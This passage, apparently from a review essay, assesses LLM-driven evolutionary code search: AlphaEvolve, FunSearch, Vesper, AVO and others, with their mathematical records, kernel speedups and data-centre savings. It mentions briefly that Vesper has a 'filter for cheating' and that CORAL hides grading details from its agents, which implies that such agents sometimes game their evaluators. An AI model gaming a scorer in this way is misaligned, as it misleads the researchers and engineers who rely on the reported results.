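Fully testing thousands of candidates takes a lot of computing when each test is slow, so AlphaEvolve can use an *evaluation cascade*, a series of increasingly hard tests in which a candidate must do well at each stage to reach the next. If the first test takes 1% of the computing of the full one and rejects nine candidates in ten, the average candidate needs 11% of the computing of a full test. A good candidate must still go through every stage, so with plenty of machines, a cascade saves computing but does not find the winner any sooner. It also loses any candidate that does badly on an early test but would have done well on the full one.

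Google DeepMind found that scoring programs on several measures often improved the main score, even when only that score mattered. This may be because programs that do well on different measures tend to differ in structure, so the prompts to the language model contain more varied examples. Users can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as simplicity.

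AlphaEvolve's database draws on islands and on *MAP-Elites*, a method that *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced. The user chooses some features of a solution, such as a program's length and running time, and divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell keeps only the best solution with those features. In the circle-packing puzzle, a long program that runs a numerical optimiser could not displace a short one that places circles by a geometric rule, because the two would occupy different cells. The rule might then survive long enough for a later edit to combine it with the optimiser. Mouret (2018) points out in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that the method needs a large number of tests. This is a serious drawback when the tests are slow.

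### How long AlphaEvolve has to wait

Like FunSearch, AlphaEvolve generates and tests many candidates at once, and its designers prioritized total output over the speed of any one candidate. A series of edits that build on one another can take much longer than in FunSearch, because Google DeepMind considers it feasible to use around 100 compute-hours to test a single candidate. The new matrix multiplication algorithm needed 15 edits during the evolution. If 15 tests ran one after another and each took 100 hours on one machine, the series would take two months. Spreading each test over 100 machines would reduce that to 15 hours. This works if a test consists of independent pieces, such as running the same search program from many random starting points, but one long training run is much harder to divide.

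For most of its mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve used a *search mode* that takes much of the trial and error out of the main loop. Each candidate is itself a search program, which has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution found so far. According to Georgiev and colleagues, one slow call to the language model can thus start a search through millions of possible solutions using little compute. The final solution often comes from a series of these programs, in which early ones make large gains and later ones make fine adjustments. The later programs are useful only after the earlier ones have run, so they must run in order.

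Google DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve's parts on matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem, with three runs per version. On both, the researchers removed evolution, so that every request started from the same program, and separately removed the background information in the request. On matrix multiplication, they also tested removing the model-written instructions, using only a small model, and letting AlphaEvolve rewrite only one function of the program. They report that every part improved results significantly, but they show the results only as curves, without figures for how much each change reduced performance, so it is hard to say which parts matter most. Two tasks are also a narrow basis for general conclusions. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) finds that progress in such systems depends jointly on the task, the search procedure, the evaluator and the model.

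### What people still supply

For both systems, a person chooses the problem, writes the evaluator and provides a starting program. With AlphaEvolve, this preparation took Georgiev and colleagues up to a few hours per problem on average. They expect that an equivalent traditional set-up would usually take much longer.

They also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. In one experiment they asked for small *Nikodym sets*, a kind of point set in geometry over a finite number system with $q$ elements. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of $q \log q$ of the full $q^2$ points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ points, a much larger number, was possible. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a number of that order, and later matched the figure they had given. The researchers knew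 this figure from the literature, but nobody can confidently give such a hint on an open problem, so tests on solved problems may make the method look better than it would be on new ones.

### Agents in place of single replies

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, as first published, get each candidate program from a single model reply. The model cannot run its code before submitting it, so a misspelled variable name can waste the candidate, and the error message can help only in a later request. Since 2025, coding agents like those in Vesper have been able to fix such errors before submitting a candidate, because they can run and repair their own code.

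Each Vesper agent works in its own copy of the code for up to an hour. When Ishibashi and colleagues compared Vesper with OpenEvolve, OpenEvolve tested roughly 1,500 candidates and used about 26,500 tokens on each. Vesper without its filter for cheating tested 452 and used about 90,000 tokens on each. Vesper passed OpenEvolve's final score after using roughly an eighth of the budget.

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget is better spent on more reasoning per candidate than on more candidates. Their data support this when the two systems are compared, but not when Vesper's own settings are compared. With the cheaper of two models, the setting that used the most tokens per candidate (465,000) reached the lowest score, 2.612, and the one that used the fewest (370,000) reached 2.63586. The better system's advantage may come more from being able to run the code than from longer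 reasoning.

They also ran OpenEvolve on the same budget as Vesper, about $392, and it reached only 2.502 after 4,239 candidates. The comparison is not entirely fair, because OpenEvolve used GPT-5.2 in this run while Vesper used GPT-5.2-Codex, a version specialised for programming. OpenEvolve had already scored 2.541 with GPT-5.2-Codex for $245.

NVIDIA's AVO, which Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, describe, gives the agent more control. They write the step that produces a new candidate in earlier systems as

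$$\text{Vary}(P) = \text{Generate}(\text{Sample}(P))$$

where $P$ is the set of stored programs and their scores. A fixed rule selects programs from $P$, and the model only generates. AVO replaces the whole step with

$$\text{Vary}(P) = \text{Agent}(P, K, f)$$

where $K$ is a library of reference documents and $f$ is the evaluator. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, decides which earlier programs to read, what to change and when to test.

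Chen and colleagues used AVO to speed up a *kernel*, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The kernel computes attention, the central operation in most language models, and engineers had spent months tuning the existing versions. In seven days the agent explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 successive versions. The final version ran up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's library and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, the leading open-source version.

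All of these steps were in a single line of descent, and at least some depended on earlier ones. In version 30, one group of threads began correcting the first half of the results while the processor was still calculating the second half, so that group's speed now affected the total time. Measurements showed that the group was short of registers, the fastest kind of memory, so in version 33 the agent gave it some from a group that had more than it needed. For one of the two types of attention, this gained another 2.1%, much of which depended on the change in version 30.

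Seven days for 500 ideas is about 20 minutes per idea, and a new version appeared about every four hours. An agent thus needs fewer candidates than a system that writes each one in a single reply, but it edits and tests each candidate many times. Counting candidates alone would therefore understate how much of the work is sequential.

Chen and colleagues also tested AVO with parts removed, running each version for 24 hours on each of two other kernels. Without the supervisor, which suggests new directions when the agent stalls or goes in circles, the final kernels took 88% and 48% longer to run. Without the reference library, they took 2% and 14% longer. AVO was also compared with OpenEvolve and two similar systems, and its kernels were about 31% faster than the best competitor's after the same number of hours on the same hardware. The comparison did not equalise what the systems spent on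 model calls.

Chen and colleagues ran eight separate copies of AVO for 32 hours, and then eight copies that shared their programs every four hours. The sharing group's best kernel took 4 to 13% less time to run than the isolated group's best, depending on the task. But Ishibashi and colleagues saw no clear benefit from letting Vesper's agents look up all earlier attempts, perhaps because reading the record used tokens that could have gone toward generating more candidates.

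Later designs differ mostly in how much of the search they leave to agents. In Vesper, a fixed rule still chooses the parent program before the agent starts, according to *AgentDiscover* (2026). AgentDiscover itself lets one agent run the entire search, while an outside program scores the results. *CORAL* (2026) has several agents work at their own pace and share notes, but hides the details of the grading from them. *AgentGA* (2026) keeps an evolutionary algorithm to choose the material each new agent starts with. Google DeepMind has also moved towards agents. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026), co-written by AlphaEvolve developer Sergey Shirobokov, describes teams of agents that improve quantum algorithms.

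## Results in mathematics and algorithm design

New mathematical results from these systems are easy to confirm. If a program prints 512 lists and no three of them break the cap set rule, a cap set of that size exists, regardless of how the program was produced. Success rates and time savings are harder to judge because they depend on failed runs and unsolved problems, which researchers often don't report.

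### Cap sets and bin packing

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, about 3% more than the earlier record of 496 given in Davis's review of the system, *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024). Romera-Paredes and colleagues did publish the failures in this case, reporting that 136 of 140 runs fell short of 512. *X-evolve* (2025), which describes a later system, reports three different cap sets of the same size.

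Mathematicians care more about how fast cap sets grow as the number of dimensions $n$ increases. The largest cap set in $n$ dimensions has roughly $C^n$ members, and before FunSearch, $C$ was known only to lie between 2.2180 and 2.756. FunSearch raised the lower bound to 2.2184, and then to 2.2202 after the researchers narrowed the search to symmetric solutions. This was the largest improvement in 20 years, and it closed about 0.4% of the gap between the bounds. Every run beat the old lower bound, so luck mattered less here.

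In the bin-packing problem, items arrive one at a time and each must be placed in a bin immediately. A standard rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that has room. FunSearch's rules typically do this only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise choose a bin where a more useful gap will remain. On simulated loads of 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 0.03% more for FunSearch's rule. On the smallest standard benchmark, the excess fell only from 5.81% to 5.30%.

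Davis, a computer scientist, doubted that this was significant. He asked which other problems the team had tried, because the paper reports four successes but not the total number of problems tried. He also could not tell whether best fit was the strongest method available to compare against. He gave the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg nearly all the credit for the symmetry that led to 2.2202.

Davis also obtained figures for the best run on the collection of 3,003 lists that FunSearch's developers used in their ablations:

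| Calls to the language model | Lists still missing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,161 |
| 840 | 468 |
| 88,548 | 75 |
| 1,732,100 | 0 |

The first 840 calls closed 60% of the gap, and closing the last 6% took 95% of the calls. A user who only needs a good solution can therefore stop very early, but setting a record often takes many more calls.

Davis expected little from the method, partly because FunSearch never gives the model a description of the problem, so a more capable model could not use its knowledge. The objection was fair, but it does not apply to AlphaEvolve, which gives the model the problem and any background the user supplies.

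### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice to 4×4 matrices takes 49. According to Google DeepMind, no one had got below 49 in the 56 years since, except in special number systems such as arithmetic with only 0 and 1, where an earlier AI system had reached 47.

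Critics can object that mathematicians already had methods with 48 or fewer. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd used the identity

$$x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 = (x_1 + y_2)(x_2 + y_1) - x_1x_2 - y_1y_2$$

The last two products each involve only one of the two matrices, so a program can calculate them once and reuse them. For 4×4 matrices this takes 32 + 8 + 8 = 48 multiplications, and Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970. But the identity holds only if the entries *commute*, which means that $x_2y_2 = y_2x_2$. Unlike numbers, matrices generally don't commute, so the identity doesn't work in fast methods that cut a large matrix into a 4×4 grid of blocks and treat each block, itself a matrix, as an entry.

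Google DeepMind replies in a footnote that the earlier methods with fewer than 49 multiplications cannot be applied recursively to larger matrices. This is correct, but the practical gain from using 48 multiplications instead of 49 is small. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, which take five levels of recursion, it reduces the number of multiplications by about 10%. For matrices of real numbers even that gain probably disappears, because one complex multiplication takes at least three real ones.

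*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) counts 54 matrix sizes, including 4×4. AlphaEvolve improved the record on 14 of them, matched it on 38, and fell short of it on two.

### From fifty problems to sixty-seven

Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems from other parts of mathematics. It matched the best known result in 75% of cases, improved on it in 20%, and did worse in the remaining 5% or so. These percentages are for problems that people had reason to think suitable. Most of the discoveries were on open problems suggested by the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, who also advised on how to set them up.

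Many of the gains were small. The table uses figures from Google DeepMind and from *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026).

| Problem | Earlier best | AlphaEvolve | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 | 0.2% |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.0008% |
| An uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.06% |
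| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | 0.3% |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.2% |

A tiny gain may be all that was left to find, so the percentages are a poor measure of difficulty. Some of the larger gains were later surpassed. On a second autocorrelation inequality, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 0.8892 to 0.8962. *ThetaEvolve* reports that people then reached 0.9414 and a later AlphaEvolve run reached 0.9610.

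Georgiev, Tao, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues set out to report failures as well as successes in their November 2025 study of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known results in most cases and improved several. One of its clearest failures was on the *Erdős discrepancy problem*. The task is to give each of the numbers 1 to $N$ a value of +1 or −1 so that the running totals along every sequence $d, 2d, 3d, \dots$ stay between −2 and 2. The longest possible pattern has 1,160 values. Without advice, AlphaEvolve reached 200 values before progress slowed.

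The researchers then suggested patterns that are at least roughly multiplicative, meaning that the value of $mn$ is the value of $m$ times the value of $n$ whenever $m$ and $n$ share no factor above 1. With this hint, AlphaEvolve reached 380 in the same amount of time, nearly double its earlier score. But the hint also steered the search towards patterns with a low maximum length, since the longest pattern that follows the rule exactly has only 344 values.

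On another problem, the best lower bound had been 0.367 for about six months. AlphaEvolve raised it to 0.389 within a few hours, with a simple set-up and no expert hints, and two mathematicians later raised it to 0.4007 by other means. AlphaEvolve was also applied to the problem of writing $N!$ as a product of $N$ factors, with the smallest factor as large as possible. It beat the initial benchmark for 20 values of $N$, and exact calculations by another method later showed that 10 of those results were the best possible.

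Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics, but for which nobody had spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. They also found it most effective across a wide range of related problems. Parallel search may therefore save more time by covering many problems at once than by solving a hard one sooner.

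### How one search stalled

The problem of sums and differences shows in detail how such a search can get stuck. For a finite set $U$ of whole numbers whose smallest member is 0, $U+U$ is the set of all sums of two members and $U-U$ is the set of all differences. For example, $U = \{0, 1, 3\}$ has six sums (0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6) and seven differences (−3 to 3). Mathematicians use an exponent $\theta$ to measure how far differences can outnumber sums. It is the largest value for which arbitrarily large sets $A$ and $B$ satisfy $|A+B| \le K|A|$ and $|A-B| \ge c\,|A+B|^{\theta}$, where $K$ and $c$ are constants and the bars denote the number of members.

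In 2007 Katalin Gyarmati, François Hennecart and Imre Ruzsa proved that any such $U$ gives a lower bound:

$$\theta \ge 1 + \frac{\log\left(|U-U|\,/\,|U+U|\right)}{\log(2\max U + 1)}$$

The small example gives 1.079. A good set has many differences, few sums and no very large members. The three mathematicians reached 1.14465 and showed that this formula cannot give more than 1.25. AlphaEvolve first found a set of 2,003 integers that gives 1.1479. After running longer, it found a set of 54,265 integers that gives 1.1584.

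Google DeepMind announced this on 14 May 2025. Eight days later, *Sums and differences of sets (improvement over AlphaEvolve)* (Gerbicz, 2025) improved the result to 1.173050. Gerbicz started from the 2007 construction, which takes all lists of $m$ non-negative whole numbers that add up to at most $L$ and turns each list into one integer by using its entries as digits. The base must be large enough that adding two of these integers never causes a carry. A single entry could be as large as $L$, so the base had to be about $2L$, which made the integers very large.

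Gerbicz noticed that the entries average at most $L/m$. Capping every entry at a small number $B$ excludes some lists but allows a smaller base, $2B+1$. He also derived formulas for the numbers of sums and differences, so his program never had to list the set. With $L = 64$, it tried every $m$ up to 128 and every $B$ up to 7 in less than a second on one processor core. The best combination, $m = 80$ and $B = 5$, gave 1.162997, already better than AlphaEvolve's result. That set has more than $10^{41}$ members. His final set has more than $10^{43{,}546}$, and confirming its score took about 15 hours.

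Zheng (2025), in *Sums and differences of sets*, then calculated that the bound from this family of sets approaches 1.173077 as the sets grow without limit. More computing on Gerbicz's sets could therefore add less than 0.00003. AlphaEvolve had published its sets as explicit lists of integers, and no computer can write out a list of $10^{41}$ integers. The record had stood since 2007 and was then broken three times within weeks, which suggests that lack of attention had also slowed progress.

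Later attempts were limited by their starting program. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) started from a program, which they attribute to AlphaEvolve, that searches only for sets of integers below 250. The best known sets are sparse, and their members can run into the millions. A language model that edits the program is likely to keep its range, and small changes to a dense set of small integers don't lead towards a sparse set of large ones. The best result was 1.1095, and all the search methods they tried did about equally well. AlphaEvolve itself evidently searched beyond this range, since its set contained 54,265 integers.

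Beck and colleagues then removed the starting code, told the model that the known solution was sparse and had tens of thousands of members, and switched to a different model with a longer time limit. The score rose to about 1.147. They describe this as a rise from about 95% to 99% of AlphaEvolve's score. That understates the change, because a set with equal numbers of sums and differences already scores 1. Counting only the part of each score above 1, the results rose from 69% to 93% of AlphaEvolve's. Because they changed several things at once, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the hint about the solution.

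### Leaving the list behind

A related question asks how far sums can outnumber differences. Here the quantity to maximise is

$$C(A) = \frac{\log(|A+A|/|A|)}{\log(|A-A|/|A|)}$$

which cannot exceed 2. AlphaEvolve found a set with 1.1219, and Georgiev and colleagues presented it as an improvement on 1.0598. But David Penman and Matthew Wells had published sets with 1.1259 in 2013, as Lin and Li (2026), in *Settling the Optimal Exponent Relating Sumsets and Difference Sets*, point out. Claims of a new record also depend on how well the authors know the literature.

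Lin and Li compare the attempts since then, including their own with Hyra, a research agent from Tencent:

| Approach | Best value of $C(A)$ |
|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 1.1219 |
| SimpleTES, a later search system, with extra training of the model, 2026 | 1.1449 |
| Hyra, searching for sets it can list, 2026 | about 1.21 |
| OpenAI's Codex with human guidance, 2026 | 1.2851 |
| Hyra, proposing constructions in words, 2026 | approaches 2 |

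Lin and Li first used the evaluator in SimpleTES, which calculates the score from a list of the set's members, so memory and running time limit the size of the set. They then let the agents describe constructions and argue for them in ordinary language, and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judge them. After about 24 hours, Hyra produced the construction behind their theorem, which shows that $C(A)$ can be arbitrarily close to 2.

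One part of the construction uses the digits 0, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9 on a clock with 12 hours. Sums of two of these digits reach every hour, but differences miss 6. This shortfall grows as numbers made of such digits get longer. With 176 digits, sums still reach every possible remainder, but differences reach fewer than 0.4% of them. A second part turns this imbalance into an exponent near 2. The first set in the family that is certain to exceed 1.2851 has about $10^{190}$ members, far too many for any evaluator that needs a list of them.

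The change made the scoring less reliable, because a language model's opinion of an argument is much less reliable than a count of sums and differences. Lin and Li used the model's judgments only to guide the search. They checked and rewrote the proof themselves, and produced a version that a computer can check. Two months later, *EvoDuet* (2026) reported an improvement on the old form of the problem, from 1.144887 to 1.144999, with a set of 509 integers. More attempts or rounds of that kind would not come near 2, no matter how many were run.

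### Cheap records in 2026

By 2026 an individual could run such a search on a home computer. Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, reports ten new Packomania records for between 101 and 114 circles, using about eight hours of computing and $27.72 in model calls. The improvements ranged from 2.4% to 5.4%, far larger than recent gains with 26 circles.

However, the program that Sander started from beat all ten records before the language model proposed anything. The old records were weak. Anyone could have beaten those for 102, 103, 105 and 106 circles by adding tiny circles to the gaps in the arrangement of 101, because the record for 101 was already higher. Over all 12 sizes that Sander tried, the model's proposals raised the total score by about 1%, from 59.39 to 59.98. Nearly all of this gain came in the first five rounds, which cost $4.96. The other nine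 cost $22.76 and added 0.02.

*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how often a search succeeds, because it includes problems with known answers. The researchers used OpenEvolve to fill grids with as many ones as possible without any three rows and three columns having ones at all nine intersections. The maximum was unknown for 44 grid sizes. For three of them, including an 11-by-21 grid with 116 ones, the search reached a known upper limit and so established the maximum. For the other 41, it produced what the researchers believe are the first explicit lower bounds, so there was no earlier record to beat.

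The search found the maximum for four of seven additional grid sizes with known answers, so some of the 41 new bounds are probably too low. Searching each grid size cost $15 to $30, and each block of 100 candidates took about ten minutes, so even a modest success rate can be worthwhile.

Mathematicians have also begun to use these systems as one tool among several. In *Large solution-free sets via combinatorial degenerations* (2026), AlphaEvolve ran searches and numerical experiments, while the human authors supplied the ideas and proofs. Shortly before submitting the paper, they learned that another mathematician had independently found a similar bound.

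### Searching for a proof

A search for a high-scoring object can show that one exists, but it can't show that there is no better one. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for a counterexample to a conjecture about products of matrices, for 14 combinations of sizes, and found none. This is weak evidence for the conjecture but doesn't prove it, because a proof would have to cover every possible case.

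A computer can check such an argument if researchers write it in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a proof that passes is just as trustworthy after a thousand failed attempts. People must still check that the formal statement means what they intended. Proofs are difficult for an evolutionary search because an almost correct proof gets no partial credit. Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded proofs from FunSearch's scope in 2023 because they saw no way to score them in enough detail. A long proof can be split into smaller claims that Lean checks separately, and several agents could work on these at once, but a person or program must first find a suitable way to divide the proof.

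The two kinds of search can also work together. For *Kakeya sets*, which contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a new construction in three dimensions over certain finite number systems. Another Google system, Deep Think, wrote a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so Georgiev and colleagues checked it by hand. Shirobokov and colleagues also combined agents with formal verification in their work on quantum algorithms.

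In 2026 general-purpose models began to settle well-known problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) credits OpenAI's models with solving many problems posed by Paul Erdős, and an internal model with ten further results, including a proof that non-sofic groups exist. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the 17-million-line proof the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

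Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, both with Lean versions, as Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. VP ≠ VNP means that no method can calculate the permanent of a matrix with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. A search that scores methods one at a time could not prove this, because the claim covers every possible method.

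Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). His account sounds more like a long collaboration than a population of programs competing for a score. The proofs show that AI can now solve problems that had resisted mathematicians for decades or longer. Judging how much of the work was parallel would require knowing how many attempts ran side by side, how many failed, and how long a chain of steps led to each proof.

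## Use in working computer systems

A scheduling rule that does well in a test can still do badly in a real data centre, where the workload keeps changing. A mathematical result such as a cap set of 512 lists doesn't have this problem. Google uses several of AlphaEvolve's programs daily, so it can measure how much they save in practice, but only some of the gains it reports come from such measurements.

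### A scheduling rule for data centres

When Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns jobs to a machine, the machine can run out of memory while many of its processors are still free. No other job can then use those processors. An early version of AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing machines. The rule it found, which Google DeepMind prints in full, gives each machine the score

$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

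where $c$ is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would take and $m$ is the share of its free memory. Borg favours the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free scores −3, and one with 20 processors and 16 gigabytes free scores −5.8. On the larger machine, the job would leave 18 processors free but only enough memory for one more job of the same kind.

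The evaluator was a simulator that used records of past workloads. Engineers tested the winning rule on recent workloads not used in the search, then introduced it across all of Google's data centres. Measurements after the rollout matched the simulator's results and showed that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. By May 2025 it had been in use for more than a year. This is the best-supported gain from AlphaEvolve, although Google DeepMind gives no details of the measurements. The risk was low because the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job.

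### Why a 23% faster kernel saves 1%

To multiply two large matrices, a chip splits them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule to choose tile sizes in a kernel that Google uses to train Gemini. The evaluator timed each candidate on TPUs, Google's AI chips, using half of a set of matrix shapes collected from real users. Engineers kept the other half to check that the rule worked on new shapes. With the new rule, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the rule experts had designed, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

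The difference between these two figures is another case of Amdahl's law. If the kernel takes up a share $s$ of training time, making it 1.23 times as fast saves

$$s\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.23}\right) \approx 0.19\,s$$

of the total. A saving of 1% therefore implies that the kernel took up about 5% of training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only that 5%. On a 100-day training run, the actual gain is one day. Google uses the new rule in production, but Google DeepMind does not say whether it timed whole training runs or calculated the 1% from the kernel's share.

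The saving in engineering time may matter more for the speed of research. According to the white paper, AlphaEvolve replaced several months of engineering effort with days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind's announcement, published the same month, puts the engineering effort at "weeks" rather than months. Both compare people's working time with a program's running time and may leave out the work of setting up the search.

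Two other results from 2025 are further from a measured saving in production. AlphaEvolve sped up an attention kernel for graphics processors by 32%, and the code that prepares the kernel's inputs and outputs by 15%. Google DeepMind tested each change on random inputs, and experts confirmed that the final code was correct, but the company did not report deploying it. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google included the change in the design of an upcoming TPU. Google's standard chip-design software independently found the same saving at a later stage, so the final chip would probably have been no worse without AlphaEvolve.

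### From Google's systems to its customers

In May 2026 Google DeepMind published a list of further uses of AlphaEvolve. In genomics, AlphaEvolve improved a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. PacBio, a maker of sequencing instruments, is using the improvements. For power grids, AlphaEvolve improved a neural network that plans how much each generator should produce. The improved network found a plan within the grid's limits in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. Google DeepMind does not name any grid that uses the network's plans.

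The list also includes Google's own infrastructure. AlphaEvolve cut by 20% the extra data that Spanner, a Google database, writes to storage for each request. It also suggested ideas for compilers that reduced the storage space software takes up by nearly 9%. Google DeepMind does not say whether these figures come from production or from tests. A search for better rules on what to keep in a cache (a small, fast memory) took two days, while earlier work had taken people months.

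AlphaEvolve had been in private preview since December 2025 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). When it became generally available in July 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) collected results and statements from 16 organisations. The payments company Klarna reports that it doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines after AlphaEvolve explored nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks. Kinaxis, which makes supply-chain software, reports over 22% better forecasts and over 90% less running time, but on benchmark data in early testing. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran AlphaEvolve on its Frontier supercomputer and calls the work "an encouraging first step", but doesn't give a speed-up.

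Klarna's doubling is hard to compare with Google's 1% improvement because their starting points differed. Klarna let the search rewrite much of a pipeline, while Google changed one kernel in a training process that its engineers had already tuned heavily. A large percentage improvement can result from a good search or a slow original program, and customer statements rarely include enough detail to tell which.

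All of these figures come from the company that sells AlphaEvolve or from customers it chose to quote. They leave out searches that found nothing useful, so a new customer can't work out the chance of success. Nobody reports giving a team of engineers the same time and budget to improve the same program. The advertising company WPP comes closest. It reports that manual work had raised the accuracy of its predictions by about 1%, compared with 5 to 10% for AlphaEvolve, but it doesn't say how much time or money either took.

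Google engineers reported failures more openly after they let an agent based on Gemini 4 Argon work overnight on a codebase of about 205,000 lines. In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) describe two optimisations that they shipped and four that they rejected in review, even though the codebase has nearly 17,000 automatic tests. The 11-hour run cut the time to prepare long sessions in memory by about 40%. Human review can still add to the time it takes to improve a real product, even when the search takes only one night.

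*ECO* (2026) describes a system that Google uses to find and fix known kinds of inefficiency throughout its code. The system measures which code uses the most computing, finds passages that resemble mistakes in a catalogue, and has a language model fix them. It runs automated tests and has a model review each change before release, then monitors whether the change helped. Google has accepted over 6,400 of these changes, which average about four lines each. The fixes are small and mostly independent, so the work suits parallel machines much better than a long chain of improvements would.

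### Ten problems from systems research

Researchers at Berkeley tested whether such searches could do part of the work behind academic papers on computer systems. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, October 2025) reported that OpenEvolve could match or beat the best published algorithms on several problems, usually within a few hours and for at most tens of dollars. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) extended the study to ten tasks. The researchers ran three search systems (OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve) with both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, making three runs of 100 iterations for each combination.

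The last column of the table counts the combinations whose average score over three runs beat the human baseline.

| Task | Main reported result | Time and maximum cost of a search | Combinations ahead on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair faulty network measurements | 11.8% better repair score | 8 hours, $15 | 6 of 6 |
| Place AI models on graphics processors | 20.9% cheaper | 1 hour, $15 | 6 of 6 |
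| Reorder tables for language-model queries | similar quality, 3.9 times faster | 1 hour, $20 | 6 of 6 |
| Order database transactions | 60% better than a simple rule | under 2 hours, $20 | 6 of 6 |
| Run jobs on cheap cloud machines in several regions | 26% cheaper than a one-region policy | 3 hours, $25 | 6 of 6 |
| Control network congestion | 49% shorter queues | 1 hour, $15 | 5 of 6 |
| Run jobs on cheap cloud machines in one region | 7% higher savings | 5 hours, $30 | 2 of 6 |
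| Balance load inside an AI model | same balance, 13 times faster | 5 hours, $15 | 1 of 6 |
| Organise a team of AI agents | 7% better | under 2 hours, $15 | 0 of 6 |
| Copy data between clouds | no improvement | 1 hour, $15 | 0 of 6 |

On half of the tasks, the choice of system and model hardly affected whether the search beat the baseline. On most of the others, the main result seems to depend on the right combination of system and model or on a lucky run. ShinkaEvolve found the load balancer that was 13 times faster, but its average score on that task was below the baseline's with both models.

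The load balancer's speedup also depends heavily on which program it is compared with. Some AI models consist of many parts called experts, and each word goes to only a few of them, so processors that hold popular experts can become overloaded. The published program for spreading the experts across processors took 693 milliseconds, an AI company's unpublished version took 19.5, and ShinkaEvolve's took 1.51. ShinkaEvolve's program is 13 times faster than the unpublished version and about 460 times faster than the published one, but people had already achieved most of the larger gain.

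ShinkaEvolve's program sorts the experts by load and assigns them to processors in a zigzag order. With four processors, the eight busiest experts go to processors 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. When the zigzag first appeared during the search, it did not help immediately and sometimes made the load balance worse. It helped only after later programs used it in several stages of the calculation. A system that kept only immediate improvements could have discarded it. Many of the other iterations produced nothing useful.

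All of these searches used automatic tests, mostly in simulators, so the gains are less certain than the 0.7% that Google measured in its data centres. The load-balancing simulator has only 168 lines of code. The times in the table leave out the time people spent describing the problem and building the evaluator, typically a few hours to a few days. Cheng and colleagues believe that developing a solution by hand takes far longer, but they did not measure this.

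In a survey of 31 doctoral students, designing algorithms took 21.5% of research time and evaluating them took 20.1%. The searches automate these two stages. If both stages took no time and nothing else changed, a project would finish only about 1.7 times as fast, because the other 58% of the time would remain.

### Starting programs and hints

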